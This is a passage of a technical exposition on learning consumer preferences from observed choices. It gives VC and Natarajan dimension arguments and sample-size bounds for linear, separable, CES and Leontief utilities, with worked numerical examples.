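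They tested utility maximisation in general and three narrower models: homothetic preferences, weak separability and expected utility with two equally likely states. Under weak separability, the ranking of bundles within one group of goods does not depend on the quantities of the others. The exact test is computationally hard, so they checked only necessary conditions. Three regressions that they fitted to the results imply these numbers of purchases, if their logarithms are natural ones, as they must be for the fits to agree:

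| Model tested | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 62–111 | 36–44 | 24–31 |
| Weak separability | 24–38 | 16–19 | 12–14 |
| Homothetic preferences | 11–12 | 11 | 11 |
| Expected utility | 13–29 | 7–9 | 4–6 |

In one of the fits, halving the departure raises the number for utility maximisation by only 37%. Even with the smaller exponent, the theoretical bound would allow it to rise more than 64-fold.

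The simulated numbers are so much smaller partly because the bound covers every possible departure and every distribution of prices, while the simulation uses one family of departures and very favourable prices. Each price ranges from 0.01 to 10, which Gauthier and colleagues say is more variation than real data usually contain. Testing is also easier than prediction, because a single cycle is enough to reject utility maximisation, whereas a prediction has to be right at prices the learner has never seen. Forty purchases may expose an irrational shopper, but passing the test doesn't mean a shopper is predictable, since every shopper passes when the budgets are parallel.

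The results also make it harder to compare models. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that utility maximisation may do well in empirical tests partly because GARP often misses small departures from it. Experiments may reject expected utility so often partly because its test detects even negligible departures.

### Three theories of choice under uncertainty

The same problem arises when people choose between gambles without knowing the odds. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) considers a person who repeatedly chooses between two acts, each of which pays an amount of money that depends on which of *n* states of the world occurs. The person is risk-neutral (an extra dollar is always worth the same to her), so the theories the paper compares differ only in how she treats uncertainty.

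In expected utility theory, the decision maker assigns a probability to each of *n* states and takes the act with the higher expected payoff. Basu and Echenique give the VC dimension of this model as *n*, but the correct value is *n* − 1, because the probabilities must sum to 1. With two states, only one probability is unknown, and it acts as a threshold, like the coffee drinker's *a*.

Many people violate this theory by preferring to bet on events whose odds they know. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite. Economists have developed more flexible theories to explain such choices, but the added flexibility makes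 these theories harder to learn.

Choquet expected utility replaces probabilities with a capacity, which gives each event a number between 0 and 1. This number never falls when the event grows to include more states, but the numbers for separate events need not add up to the number for their union. A bet that pays $1 if an event occurs is worth the event's capacity in dollars. With ten states, 252 events contain exactly five states, and none of these events contains another. Each can therefore have a capacity above or below 0.5 regardless of the others. If an experimenter offers a choice between each of the 252 bets and a certain 50 cents, any pattern of answers fits the theory, so the VC dimension is at least 252. Basu and Echenique also give an upper bound of 2ⁿ + 1 for n states, because the value of an act is a linear function of a list with one entry for each event.

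In max-min expected utility, a person has a convex set of probability distributions and judges each act by its lowest expected payoff over the set. With three or more states, the VC dimension is infinite. The three-state case shows why. Each possible distribution is a point in a triangle. When the person chooses between an act and a sure amount of money, the distributions under which the act's expected payoff is below the sure amount lie on one side of a straight line. She accepts the act only if her set contains no point on that side.

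Lines can cut any number of separate slivers off the edge of a disc inside the triangle. Her set could be the disc with any selection of these slivers removed, since the remaining shape is always convex. She accepts an act exactly when its sliver is missing, so every pattern of answers is possible. With two states, the set of distributions is a segment with two ends, and Basu and Echenique find a VC dimension of 2.

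| Theory | 2 states | 10 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 9 | 19 |
| Choquet expected utility | 2 to 5 | 252 to 1,025 | 184,756 to 1,048,577 |
| Max-min expected utility | 2 | infinite | infinite |

With 20 states and ε = δ = 0.05, the realisable rate of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε is about 440 observed choices for expected utility and at least 3.7 million for Choquet expected utility. An analyst can make max-min expected utility learnable by assuming that the person's set of distributions is a polygon, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with a limited number of corners. Basu and Echenique note that the VC dimension is then finite.

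They also describe a theory's VC dimension as the length of the longest questionnaire whose answers could never contradict the theory. For max-min expected utility, a theorist who picks her own questions can write such a questionnaire at any length sceptics demand, so she can always produce supporting evidence.

### Testing a proposed class

The budget, bet and sliver examples all suggest the same procedure. The analyst looks for a set of cases in which the class permits every combination of choices, then checks whether the set can grow without limit while still permitting every combination. If it can, and each choice has only two possible answers, the class is unlearnable.

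Even a class of preferences that looks narrow can have an infinite VC dimension. Suppose a person has an ideal amount of sugar in her coffee and likes other amounts less the further they are above it or below it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If her ideal is five grams, she could prefer either amount in the pair four and six, either amount in the pair three and seven, and so on for any number of pairs around five. Her choice in one pair doesn't restrict her choice in the others, so every pattern of answers is possible and the VC dimension is infinite. Basu and Echenique give single-peaked preferences as an example of a finite VC dimension, but they overlook pairs on opposite sides of the peak. If only the distance from the ideal matters, she prefers the smaller of two amounts exactly when her ideal lies below their midpoint. The class then reduces to a threshold, with a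 VC dimension of 1.

If the search for such cases fails, the analyst needs an argument that limits the VC dimension. There always is one when the list of options is finite. Each pair that the person compares can be drawn as a line joining two options. If the lines form no loop, every possible set of answers fits some ranking. If they do form a loop, some sets of answers are circular, and no ranking fits them. With *N* options, at most N − 1 lines can avoid a loop, so the VC dimension of all possible rankings is N − 1. For 100 options, the VC dimension is 99, and learning an arbitrary ranking takes on the order of 2,000 random comparisons for ε = δ = 0.05.

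Basu and Echenique extend the result for pairs to larger menus using the P-dimension, which Gil Kalai introduced in 2003 for choice functions, the rules that pick one option from each menu. The P-dimension of a class of choice functions is the largest number of menus, each with one marked option, such that for every subset of those menus, some function in the class picks the marked option in exactly that subset. If a class of preferences has finite VC dimension, the corresponding choice functions have finite P-dimension, as long as menus have a maximum size.

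With infinitely many options, the analyst can instead count how often an answer changes as the unknown parameters vary. Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, study choices between payment plans that last *T* periods. If the person can weight the periods in any way that makes later ones count for less, the VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1. Under exponential discounting, the weight of period *t* is rᵗ for a single unknown *r* between 0 and 1. The difference in value between two plans is then a polynomial in *r* that can change sign at most T − 1 times.

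A set of *m* questions therefore has at most m(T − 1) values of *r* at which an answer can change. The number of possible answer patterns grows only in proportion to *m*, but shattering requires 2ᵐ patterns. For daily payments over a year, no set of 14 questions can be shattered, whereas arbitrary declining weights give a VC dimension of at least 364. Chase and Prasad prove that the dimension grows only logarithmically with *T* for exponential discounting and two other common forms. The rule based on sin(θx) also has a single parameter, but its predictions can change any number of times as θ varies, so it has no such limit.

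PAC learning requires a guarantee for every distribution of cases, so an unlearnable class can still be usable if the analyst knows which cases will arise. If a canteen rotates through the same 30 menus and a customer always makes the same choice from each, the canteen can learn those choices by recording each one once, without assuming anything about the customer's utility function.

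## Counting the observations needed for linear utilities

A linear utility over *d* goods has d − 1 unknown numbers. With two goods there is only one, and 74 days of purchases are enough to learn it when ε = δ = 0.05. For *d* goods, Zadimoghaddam and Roth gave an algorithm that is guaranteed to work with a number of observations that grows as d². Balcan and colleagues later reduced this to roughly *d*, and no learner can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

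A linear utility gives a bundle the value v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v_d x_d, where x_i is the quantity of good *i* and v_i is the value of one unit. Only the ratios between the values affect what the shopper buys. As in both papers, the shop stocks one unit of each good, and the shopper can buy any fraction of it.

### Buying in order of value per dollar

The shopper ranks the goods by v_i/p_i, their value per dollar. She buys all of the top good, then all of the next, until her money runs out, so she buys only part of at most one good, the last. No other bundle can be better, because if she bought some of good *j* while good *i* offered more value per dollar and was still available, moving a dollar from *j* to *i* would raise her utility by v_i/p_i − v_j/p_j.

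Suppose a buyer values a unit of coffee at 0.5, a unit of tea at 0.3 and a unit of sugar at 0.2. If each costs $1 and she has $1.50, she buys all the coffee and half the tea.

An observer can reverse this reasoning to infer a buyer's relative values from her purchases. If she buys more of good *i* than of good *j*, then *i* gives her at least as much value per dollar, so v_i/v_j is at least p_i/p_j.

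### Bounding every ratio

Zadimoghaddam and Roth's all-pairs algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on v_i/v_j for each pair of goods, starting at zero and infinity. When the shopper buys more of *i* than of *j*, the algorithm raises the lower bound to p_i/p_j, unless it is already higher. When she buys more of *j* than of *i*, the algorithm lowers the upper bound to p_i/p_j, unless it is already lower. (The published pseudocode has a misprint in the condition for the upper bound.) To predict a purchase, the algorithm takes any set of values that satisfies all the bounds and computes what a shopper with those values would buy.

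Three purchases narrow the ratio of coffee's value to tea's as follows:

| Prices of coffee, tea and sugar | Budget | Purchase | Bounds on coffee ÷ tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1, $1 | $1 | 1 unit of coffee | 1 to ∞ |
| $2, $1, $1 | $1 | 1 unit of tea | 1 to 2 |
| $1.50, $1, $1 | $1.50 | 1 unit of coffee | 1.5 to 2 |

The true ratio is 1.67. The learner can infer much less about sugar. The shopper never bought any, so her purchases set no upper limit on how many times more she values coffee than sugar.

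A gap in the bounds doesn't always matter. Suppose coffee costs $1.75 and tea costs $1, and the learner can't tell which gives the buyer more value per dollar. With $2.75 to spend, the buyer gets all the available coffee and tea, whichever she buys first. The proof therefore counts only days on which she buys different quantities of the two goods.

For each pair, take the range of price ratios just below the true v_i/v_j that is wide enough for the following event to have probability δ/d²: the day's price ratio falls in the range and she buys more of *i* than of *j*. One such day in the sample brings the lower bound into the range. Take a matching range above the true ratio for the upper bound. By the same calculation as for two goods, the probability that the sample misses a given range is at most δ/d² when

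m = d² ln(d²/δ)/δ.

There are d(d − 1) ranges, so with probability at least 1 − δ the sample includes at least one day in every range. The algorithm then errs on a new day only if that day falls in one of the ranges, which happens with probability below δ.

For ten goods and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 15,200 purchases. But the learner's chosen values can be wrong on only one side of each true ratio, so with separate ε and δ the same argument shows that d(d − 1)/(2ε) × ln(d(d − 1)/δ) purchases are enough. That is about 6,700 for ten goods and, as before, 74 for two.

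The count is still quadratic because the argument treats every pair as a separate problem, although d − 1 of the ratios determine all the others. A different argument shows that the all-pairs algorithm needs far fewer than d² purchases when there are many goods. Whether a set of values predicts a given purchase correctly depends on at most d²/4 comparisons of value per dollar. Each comparison corresponds to a flat boundary in the (d − 1)-dimensional space of possible values. The boundaries from *m* purchases cut that space into at most about (md)^(d−1) regions, so there are at most that many patterns of right and wrong predictions. The usual VC argument then shows that any values that fit all the purchases will predict well after on the order of (d log(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε purchases. This bound applies to the all-pairs algorithm because it always outputs values that fit.

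### Learning all the values at once

Balcan and colleagues treat the problem as classification with many possible answers. In what they call a *D*-dimensional linear class, each answer is described by *D* numbers, and a rule picks the answer whose numbers have the highest weighted sum, using fixed weights. For a shopper with linear utility, the answers are bundles, the numbers are the quantities of each good, and the weights are how much she values each good, so *D* is the number of goods.

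The rule must not pick a bundle she can't afford, so Balcan and colleagues let it choose only among admissible bundles, which cost exactly her budget and contain a fractional amount of at most one good. Her best bundle is always admissible. If she can afford everything, the only admissible bundle is one unit of every good.

Each purchase then implies that her values give the purchased bundle a higher total than every other admissible bundle. Many sets of values usually satisfy these conditions. A multiclass support vector machine (SVM) finds the shortest vector of values for which each purchased bundle's total exceeds that of every alternative by at least 1. The direction of this vector separates the purchased bundles from the alternatives by the widest margin.

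In the example, only two comparisons matter. At $2 for coffee, she preferred a unit of tea to half a unit of coffee, so v₂ − v₁/2 must be at least 1. At $1.50, she preferred a unit of coffee to a unit of tea plus a third of a unit of coffee, so (2/3)v₁ − v₂ must be at least 1. Adding these gives v₁ ≥ 12, and the first inequality then gives v₂ ≥ 7. The SVM's answer is (12, 7, 0), so the ratio of coffee's value to tea's is 1.71. Sugar gets a value of zero because no purchase requires a higher one.

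### Finding the second-best bundle

The number of comparisons could make this impractical, since one day can have up to 1,260 admissible bundles with ten goods and about 3.2 quadrillion with fifty. Standard convex optimisation methods avoid listing them all. For each trial set of values, they require only one comparison that fails, or confirmation that none does. It is enough to compare each purchased bundle with the highest-valued alternative, which is the second-best admissible bundle if the trial values rank the purchased one first.

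Balcan and colleagues prove that the second-best bundle differs from the best by a transfer of money from exactly one good to exactly one other. If the last good the buyer takes from her list is only partly in the basket, the transfer moves money into or out of that good. If every good in the basket is complete, the money goes to the next good on the list. In both cases, at most d − 1 bundles need checking.

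For example, when all three goods cost $1 and she has $1.50, her best bundle is worth 0.65. Moving 50 cents from tea to sugar gives a bundle worth 0.6, and moving 50 cents from coffee to tea gives one worth 0.55. The bundle of coffee and sugar is therefore second-best, and the other three admissible bundles don't need to be checked.

### Why few purchases determine the answer

In the three-purchase example, deleting the first purchase would not change the SVM's answer. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, proved that at most *d* purchases are ever needed to determine their learner's answer. The learner subtracts each rival bundle from the purchased one, takes the smallest convex shape that contains all these differences, and outputs the point of the shape nearest to zero. That point lies on a flat face of the shape, so it is a weighted average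 of at most *d* differences, which come from at most *d* purchases. Balcan and colleagues showed that this learner and the SVM choose the same values, up to scale.

A learner whose answer rests on only *d* of its *m* purchases has in effect passed a test on the other m − d. Consider any *d* purchases and the values they lead to. If those values mispredict more than a share ε of days, they fit all the remaining purchases with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−d). Multiplying this by the number of ways to choose *d* purchases from *m* bounds the probability that the learner ends up with such values. Up to a constant factor, the number of purchases that keeps the product below δ is

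(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

Learning theorists call this a compression argument because the *d* purchases are a compressed version of the sample. For ten goods and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 660 purchases, ignoring its constant. Calculating the product directly gives 1,147. General statements of the theorem can be much looser. The version in *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme* (2022) has a constant of 8 and would require about 6,400 purchases if its logarithms are natural.

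The factor log(1/ε) is also unnecessary. The SVM is stable, meaning that its answer stays the same if we delete purchases it doesn't depend on. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, proved that stable compression needs only about (d + log(1/δ))/ε observations. Their theorem is for yes-or-no answers, but *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) notes that it also holds for larger sets of answers.

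Stability helps because we can count choices of blocks instead of choices of individual purchases. If we divide the sample into 2d equal blocks, the *d* decisive purchases occupy at most *d* of them, so at least *d* blocks, or half the sample, contain no decisive purchases and can serve as the test. There are fewer than 4ᵈ ways to choose *d* blocks, however large the sample is, whereas the number of ways to choose *d* purchases grows with *m*. With the constants from Bousquet and colleagues, 695 purchases are enough for ten goods.

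Using a different method, Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026) show in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* that the error after *T* error-free choices is of the same order, d/T. According to *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026), they treat each observation as a random constraint on the unknown weights and apply a 2008 theorem by Marco Campi and Simone Garatti about optimisation under random constraints. The theorem, which also covers the SVM, bounds the probability that the error exceeds ε by the chance of getting fewer than *d* heads in *m* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For ten goods, 311 purchases are enough.

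### The fewest purchases that could be enough

Balcan and colleagues show that no learner can do much better by using the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to cases with more than two possible answers. The dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of cases with this property: each case can be assigned two different answers so that, whichever of the two is picked for each case, some rule in the class gives exactly the picked answers.

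For linear utilities over *d* goods, this number is at least d − 1. The shopper has $1 on each of d − 1 days. On day *j*, good 1 and good j + 1 cost $1 each, and everything else costs $10. A unit of good 1 is worth 1 to her, and a unit of each other good is worth either 2 or ½. On day *j* she buys good j + 1 if it is worth 2 and good 1 if it is worth ½, since the expensive goods give at most 0.2 per dollar. Each day's purchase depends on a different value, so every pattern of purchases is possible. (Balcan and colleagues use 2 and 1, which leaves her indifferent on some days, and their printed price vectors number the cheap goods wrongly.)

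By the same argument as for shattered sets, this gives a lower bound of order

(d − 1 + log(1/δ))/ε.

With ten goods there are nine such days. Suppose each has a probability just above 5%, and the rest of the time she can afford everything, so those purchases reveal nothing. The learner can only guess on any of the nine days missing from the sample. Each guess is wrong half the time, and one wrong guess pushes the error above 5%. After 87 purchases, the chance of at least one wrong guess is still more than 5%, so no learner can guarantee ε = δ = 0.05 with fewer than 88 purchases.

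Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved that the Natarajan dimension of any *d*-dimensional linear class is at most *d*, which nearly settles its value for linear utilities. But the Natarajan dimension could not have replaced the compression argument, because a small value alone doesn't guarantee that a class of demand functions is learnable. Quantities of divisible goods can take infinitely many values, and Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* that some classes with a Natarajan dimension of 1 are unlearnable when the number of possible answers is unlimited.

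The results for ten goods and ε = δ = 0.05 compare as follows:

| Result | Formula | Constants dropped | Constants included |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, original analysis | d² ln(d²/δ)/δ | 15,200 | 15,200 |
| SVM, compression | (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε | 660 | 1,147 |
| SVM, stable compression | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε | 260 | 695 |
| SVM, random constraints | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε | 260 | 311 |
| Lower bound for any learner | (d − 1 + ln(1/δ))/ε | 240 | 88 |

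The number of observations needed in the worst case is therefore between 88 and 311. The 240 in the table is not a proven minimum, because the constant in the lower bound is less than 1.

According to Balcan and colleagues, their count also holds when prices include volume discounts or when the shop sells only whole items, though the learner may then need much more computing time. It also holds for predicting the shopper's complete ranking of the goods by value per dollar, which depends on the same *d* values as predicting one purchase, though it seems a harder task. An observer who can set the prices needs to see fewer purchases than one who cannot.

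### Prices that follow no fixed distribution

The PAC counts assume that each day's prices come from the same distribution, but research on online inverse linear optimization allows prices to be set arbitrarily. Each day, after the prices are set, the learner recommends a bundle and the shopper then reveals her own choice. Without a distribution, there is no error rate to bound, so researchers measure the total utility lost by the recommendations over all the days.

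That total can stay finite even if the learner never stops making mistakes. A hostile seller could set the price ratio of coffee to tea in the middle of the learner's remaining range every day, and the learner would guess wrong half the time forever. But each purchase halves the range, so the next mistake is about half as large.

With *d* goods, the best possible total loss is of order √d, however long the process lasts. Sakaue (2026) proved this in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* for values and bundles scaled to have length at most 1. The guarantee has little practical use so far. Its constant is 2²¹, so the bound for ten goods is about 6.6 million. Since the loss on a single day can never exceed 2, this bound is uninformative for the first 3.3 million days. Sakaue's algorithm may also need computing time that grows exponentially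 with *d*. An earlier 2026 method by Cai and colleagues has a bound of order *d* and takes only one optimisation and about d² arithmetic steps a day.

If the shop sells only whole packets, the learner can eventually stop making mistakes. With ten goods and at most one packet of each, there are 29,524 possible differences between two bundles, ignoring which bundle comes first. A learner whose estimate is always consistent with past purchases never misjudges the same difference twice, so it makes at most 29,524 mistakes. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves more generally that the number of mistakes is finite for whole-number choices with a unique best option, and bounds the total lost utility by a quantity that grows only polynomially with *d*.

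### A shopper who makes mistakes

If some purchases contradict others, no set of values fits them all and the SVM has no solution. Balcan and colleagues show that compression also gives an agnostic guarantee. Suppose the best linear utility mispredicts the shopper on a share η of days. Then a number of purchases of order

(d log(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε²

is enough to keep the learner's error below η + ε with probability 1 − δ. For ten goods and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 22,400 without its constant, compared with 660 when she never errs. Most of the increase is unavoidable in the worst case. Cohen and colleagues cite a lower bound proportional to the Natarajan dimension divided by ε², and including the usual term for δ gives about 4,800 here.

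The guarantee holds however her mistakes depend on prices and budgets. She may choose wrongly at random, or make the same mistake whenever sugar is cheap. But the days have to be independent, so her mistakes must not depend on what she bought the day before. The learner doesn't need a model of why she makes mistakes, though it can exploit one if it has it, such as a model in which mistakes are more likely between nearly equal options.

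The guarantee also concerns what she buys, including her mistakes. If she buys too much coffee because the shop displays it by the till, the learner will correctly predict that she will keep doing so, but it will overestimate how much she values coffee.

Small mistakes are also a problem, because a prediction counts as right only if it matches her purchase exactly. Suppose she follows her linear utility except that she always leaves 2% of her budget unspent. The best linear utility then mispredicts her purchase whenever she can't afford everything. If she can never afford everything, η is 100% and the guarantee is vacuous, even though she behaves almost exactly as the theory predicts.

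Computing the values is also harder. When she has $1 to spend, two goods cost $1 and the others cost far more, her purchase ranks one of the two goods above the other. Finding the values that fit the most purchases of this kind then means finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest of them. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently for large numbers of goods.

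*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) avoids some of these problems by weighting the shopper's mistakes by how much utility she loses from them. If she loses Δ in total over *T* days, the learner's total loss is of order d ln T + √(Δ d ln T). For ten goods and 1,000 days, the first term is about 69. If she makes a mistake every day but loses only 0.001 each time, Δ is 1 and the second term adds about 8. If she makes a mistake on 300 days and loses 0.5 each time, Δ is 150 and the second term adds about 102.

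## Counting the observations for separable, CES and Leontief utilities

With a linear utility, the tenth bar of soap is worth as much as the first, and a good's value never depends on which other goods the buyer has. Economists use other classes of utility function when these assumptions are too crude. The number of observed purchases needed to learn the utility function ranges from one for a Leontief utility to tens of millions in one analysis of separable utilities.

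| Class | Utility of a bundle | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Separable concave | v₁(x₁) + … + v_d(x_d), where each curve gets flatter as the quantity rises | A second bar of soap is worth less than the first, however much coffee is in the cupboard |
| CES | (a₁x₁^ρ + … + a_d x_d^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ at most 1 | A household drinks both coffee and tea and shifts towards whichever gets cheaper |
| Leontief | The smallest of x₁/a₁, …, x_d/a_d | Pancakes take milk, flour and baking powder in fixed proportions, and extra flour alone makes no more of them |

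CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". The elasticity, 1/(1 − ρ), is the percentage by which the ratio of two quantities changes when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%. At ρ = 1 the utility is linear. As ρ falls, the shopper substitutes less readily, until in the extreme case, a Leontief utility, she doesn't substitute at all. As before, the goods are divisible and the shop stocks one unit of each.

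### Diminishing returns, good by good

A shopper with a separable concave utility spends her money so that the last cent on coffee adds as much utility as the last cent on soap, unless one of them runs out or isn't worth buying at all.

No number of observed purchases is enough to predict a buyer's bundles exactly, even with two goods. Suppose coffee and soap both cost $1 a unit and her budgets are $0.50, $0.52, $0.54 and so on. At each budget she splits her money equally, then shifts 0.2 cents towards either coffee or soap. When her budget rises by two cents, she buys more of both goods, whichever way she shifts the money. Any path along which both quantities rise fits some separable concave utility, because the two goods' marginal utilities can be chosen to stay equal as they fall along it. Every pattern of shifts is therefore possible, and closer budgets with smaller shifts extend the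 pattern to any length. But a learner that guesses these shifts wrongly still picks a bundle that gives her almost as much utility, so Zadimoghaddam and Roth require only a nearly optimal bundle.

Their algorithm extends the all-pairs method for linear utilities, which bounds the ratio of values for every pair of goods. With diminishing returns, the value of a little more coffee depends on how much she already has. The algorithm therefore considers the slope of each good's curve at k + 1 evenly spaced quantities, from none to the full unit, and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the ratio of every two slopes.

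For example, let *k* be 10, and suppose she buys 0.37 units of coffee at $2 a unit and 0.52 units of soap at $1. The slope of her coffee curve at 0.37 must be twice the slope of her soap curve at 0.52. Slopes fall as quantities rise, so coffee's slope at 0.3 is at least twice soap's slope at 0.6, and coffee's slope at 0.4 is at most twice soap's slope at 0.5. To predict a purchase, the algorithm uses these bounds to find the grid step in which she would stop buying each good. It predicts that she buys each good up to the start of its step, then spends the remaining money on equal extra amounts of the goods she would buy some but not all of.

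The number of purchases has the same form as in the linear case, with d(k + 2) slopes in place of *d* values:

m = (d(k + 2))² ln((d(k + 2))²/δ)/δ, up to a constant factor.

The grid must be fine enough that slopes change little within a step. Zadimoghaddam and Roth set the number of steps, *k*, to at least 2Q/ε times the largest ratio of budget to price, where *Q* is an upper bound on how fast the slopes change. If each of ten goods contributes 0.1(2x − x²) to a utility that runs from 0 to 1, and the budget never exceeds five times the price of any good, then *Q* is 0.2. For ε = 0.05, the grid needs 40 steps. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 53 million purchases, compared with 15,200 for linear utilities.

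With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the predicted bundle gives at most ε less utility than the best one, or contains at most ε less of each good. In this example, having ε less of every good lowers her utility by at most 2ε. Halving ε doubles the number of grid steps and so roughly quadruples the number of purchases.

### Treating each segment as a separate good

Much of that number comes from the quadratic factor. Balcan and colleagues use a different approach that avoids this factor when each curve consists of a few straight segments, at most κ. They assume that the learner knows the length of each segment but not its slope.

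Suppose the first half-unit of coffee is worth 0.8 per unit, the second half-unit is worth 0.2 per unit, and soap is always worth 0.5 per unit. The learner can treat the two halves of the coffee as separate goods that happen to have the same price. With $1 to spend and both goods at $1, she buys the more valuable half of the coffee and then half a unit of soap. She never buys the second half of the coffee before the first, because it always offers less per dollar. Her utility is therefore linear in κd artificial goods, and the theorem for linear utilities gives a sufficient number of purchases of order

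(κd log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

Ten goods with three segments each have 30 unknown slopes. The Campi–Garatti bound is then about 790 purchases, compared with 311 for ten goods with linear utilities.

If the lengths are unknown, this conversion fails because the learner can't tell which segment a purchase ends in. Balcan and colleagues learn the lengths only by letting the learner choose prices and budgets. An observer who cannot choose them still learns something about the lengths, because the shopper stops in the middle of a segment for at most one good. Every other quantity she buys reaches exactly the end of a segment.

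Unknown lengths don't greatly increase the number of purchases needed. Whether a candidate utility predicts a purchase correctly depends only on where the purchased quantities fall among its segments and which segments offer more utility per dollar. Each of these comparisons divides the space of unknown slopes and lengths along a flat boundary. By the same region-counting argument as for linear utilities, on the order of (κd log(κd/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε purchases are enough for any candidate that fits them all to predict well. With ten goods and three segments each, the unknown lengths raise the number of unknowns from 30 to 50. The learner still needs to know an upper limit on κ, and finding a candidate that fits may take much more computing time.

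### Two purchases for a CES utility

The shopper with a CES utility buys some of every good she values. For positive ρ, the outer power 1/ρ doesn't affect which bundle is best, so she maximises the sum of a_j x_j^ρ, and a little more of good *j* adds utility at the rate ρa_j x_j^(ρ−1). If her money runs out before any good does, this rate divided by the price must be the same for every good. For any two goods *j* and *k*, it follows that

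a_j/a_k = (p_j/p_k)(x_j/x_k)^(1−ρ).

The same equation holds when ρ is negative.

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the weights are 2/3 for coffee and 1/3 for tea. With $0.50 to spend, she makes these purchases:

| Price of coffee | Price of tea | Coffee bought | Tea bought | Coffee ÷ tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 4 |
| $1 | $2 | 0.444 | 0.028 | 16 |

An observer who knows neither ρ nor the weights can recover both. The ratio of the weights is the same on both days, so 4^(1−ρ) must equal half of 16^(1−ρ). That gives 4^(1−ρ) = 2, so ρ is 0.5. The first purchase then gives a weight ratio of 4^0.5 = 2, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

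Two purchases are enough to learn a CES utility function over any number of goods, because once the observer knows ρ, a single purchase gives all the weights. Relative prices must differ between the two purchases, since at the same relative prices the consumer would buy the goods in the same proportions.

When the learner cannot choose the prices, Balcan and colleagues' bound for CES utilities is of order d/ε and requires a known ρ. They replace each quantity x_j with x_j^ρ, which makes the utility linear in the weights, and then apply the theorem for linear utilities.

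Two purchases at different relative prices are enough if the goods never run out, but a limited stock can make more necessary. Suppose a shopper can afford almost everything and buys the full unit of every good but one. The quantity of that good depends only on how much money is left, so the learner finds out only which good she was most willing to cut back. In the worst case, each day's prices leave just two goods she might cut back, and one day's purchase gives no information about the next day's pair. The learner then needs on the order of d/ε purchases, as with linear utilities.

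### One purchase for a Leontief utility

Suppose that a cook's pancake batter takes 0.62 units of milk, 0.33 of flour and 0.05 of baking powder for each unit of utility. Buying any ingredient beyond these proportions would waste money, so if she can afford β units of utility, she buys β × a_j of each ingredient j, where a_j is its weight in the recipe. If every ingredient costs $1 a unit and she has $0.50 to spend, she buys 0.31 units of milk, 0.165 of flour and 0.025 of baking powder. Because the weights sum to 1, dividing each quantity by the total of 0.5 gives the weights exactly.

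A buyer with a Leontief utility wants goods in fixed proportions, like someone buying ingredients for batter. Prices change how much batter she can afford but not the proportions, so any one purchase reveals her preferences completely. This holds even if the milk runs out, because she then stops buying the other ingredients too. Balcan and colleagues ensure that she stops by assuming that she buys the cheapest of her equally good bundles.

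### Purchases and utility values as data

An observer might instead learn the utility of bundles directly, for example by handing the shopper random bundles and asking how much each is worth to her. This looks like better information than a purchase. Balcan and colleagues compare the two kinds of data, and their bounds have these orders, leaving out logarithms:

| Class | Observed purchases | Observed utility values |
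|---|---|---|
| Linear | d/ε | d/ε |
| Separable, κ segments of known length | κd/ε | κd/ε |
| CES with known ρ | d/ε | d/ε |
| Leontief | 1 | d/ε |

For Leontief utilities, values are far less informative than purchases. Suppose a shopper values a bundle of 0.62 units of milk, 0.9 of flour and 0.5 of baking powder at 1. That value depends only on the ingredient that is scarcest relative to its weight, here the milk, but the observer doesn't know which one it is. She can infer only that the weights are at most 0.62, 0.9 and 0.5, and that at least one weight equals its limit.

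The learner in Balcan and colleagues' analysis keeps the lowest limit it has observed for each ingredient. It learns the precise weight of baking powder only from bundles where baking powder is the scarce ingredient. If one bundle in 100 is like this, the learner needs about 100 bundles on average to measure that weight. Balcan and colleagues prove that d ln(d/δ)/ε values are enough, which is about 1,060 for ten goods with ε = δ = 0.05. In the worst case, each ingredient is scarce only in its own rare kind of bundle, so no learner can avoid the factor of d/ε.

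When the shopper chooses the bundle herself, she buys no ingredient in excess. Every ingredient therefore limits her utility, and her purchase gives *d* exact numbers, while a utility value gives only one.

With linear utilities, the values of *d* bundles can determine the weights exactly, because they give *d* equations, which have one solution unless some of the equations follow from the others. The PAC bound is larger because it also covers distributions that rarely produce the bundles needed. Purchases by a shopper with linear utility give only inequalities, since she would buy the same bundle for a whole range of weights. A Leontief or CES shopper, however, buys goods in different proportions whenever the weights change, so an exact record of her purchase identifies the weights.

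### Rounded quantities, noise and a wrong class

The one- and two-purchase results depend on that exactness. Suppose a shop records quantities to the nearest tenth of a unit. It then records the pancake ingredients as 0.3 units of milk, 0.2 of flour and no baking powder, so the learner concludes that baking powder is useless and predicts only bundles that are worth nothing to the shopper. A larger purchase would help. With $1.61 she could buy almost all the milk, and the rounded quantities would give weights of 0.625, 0.313 and 0.063.

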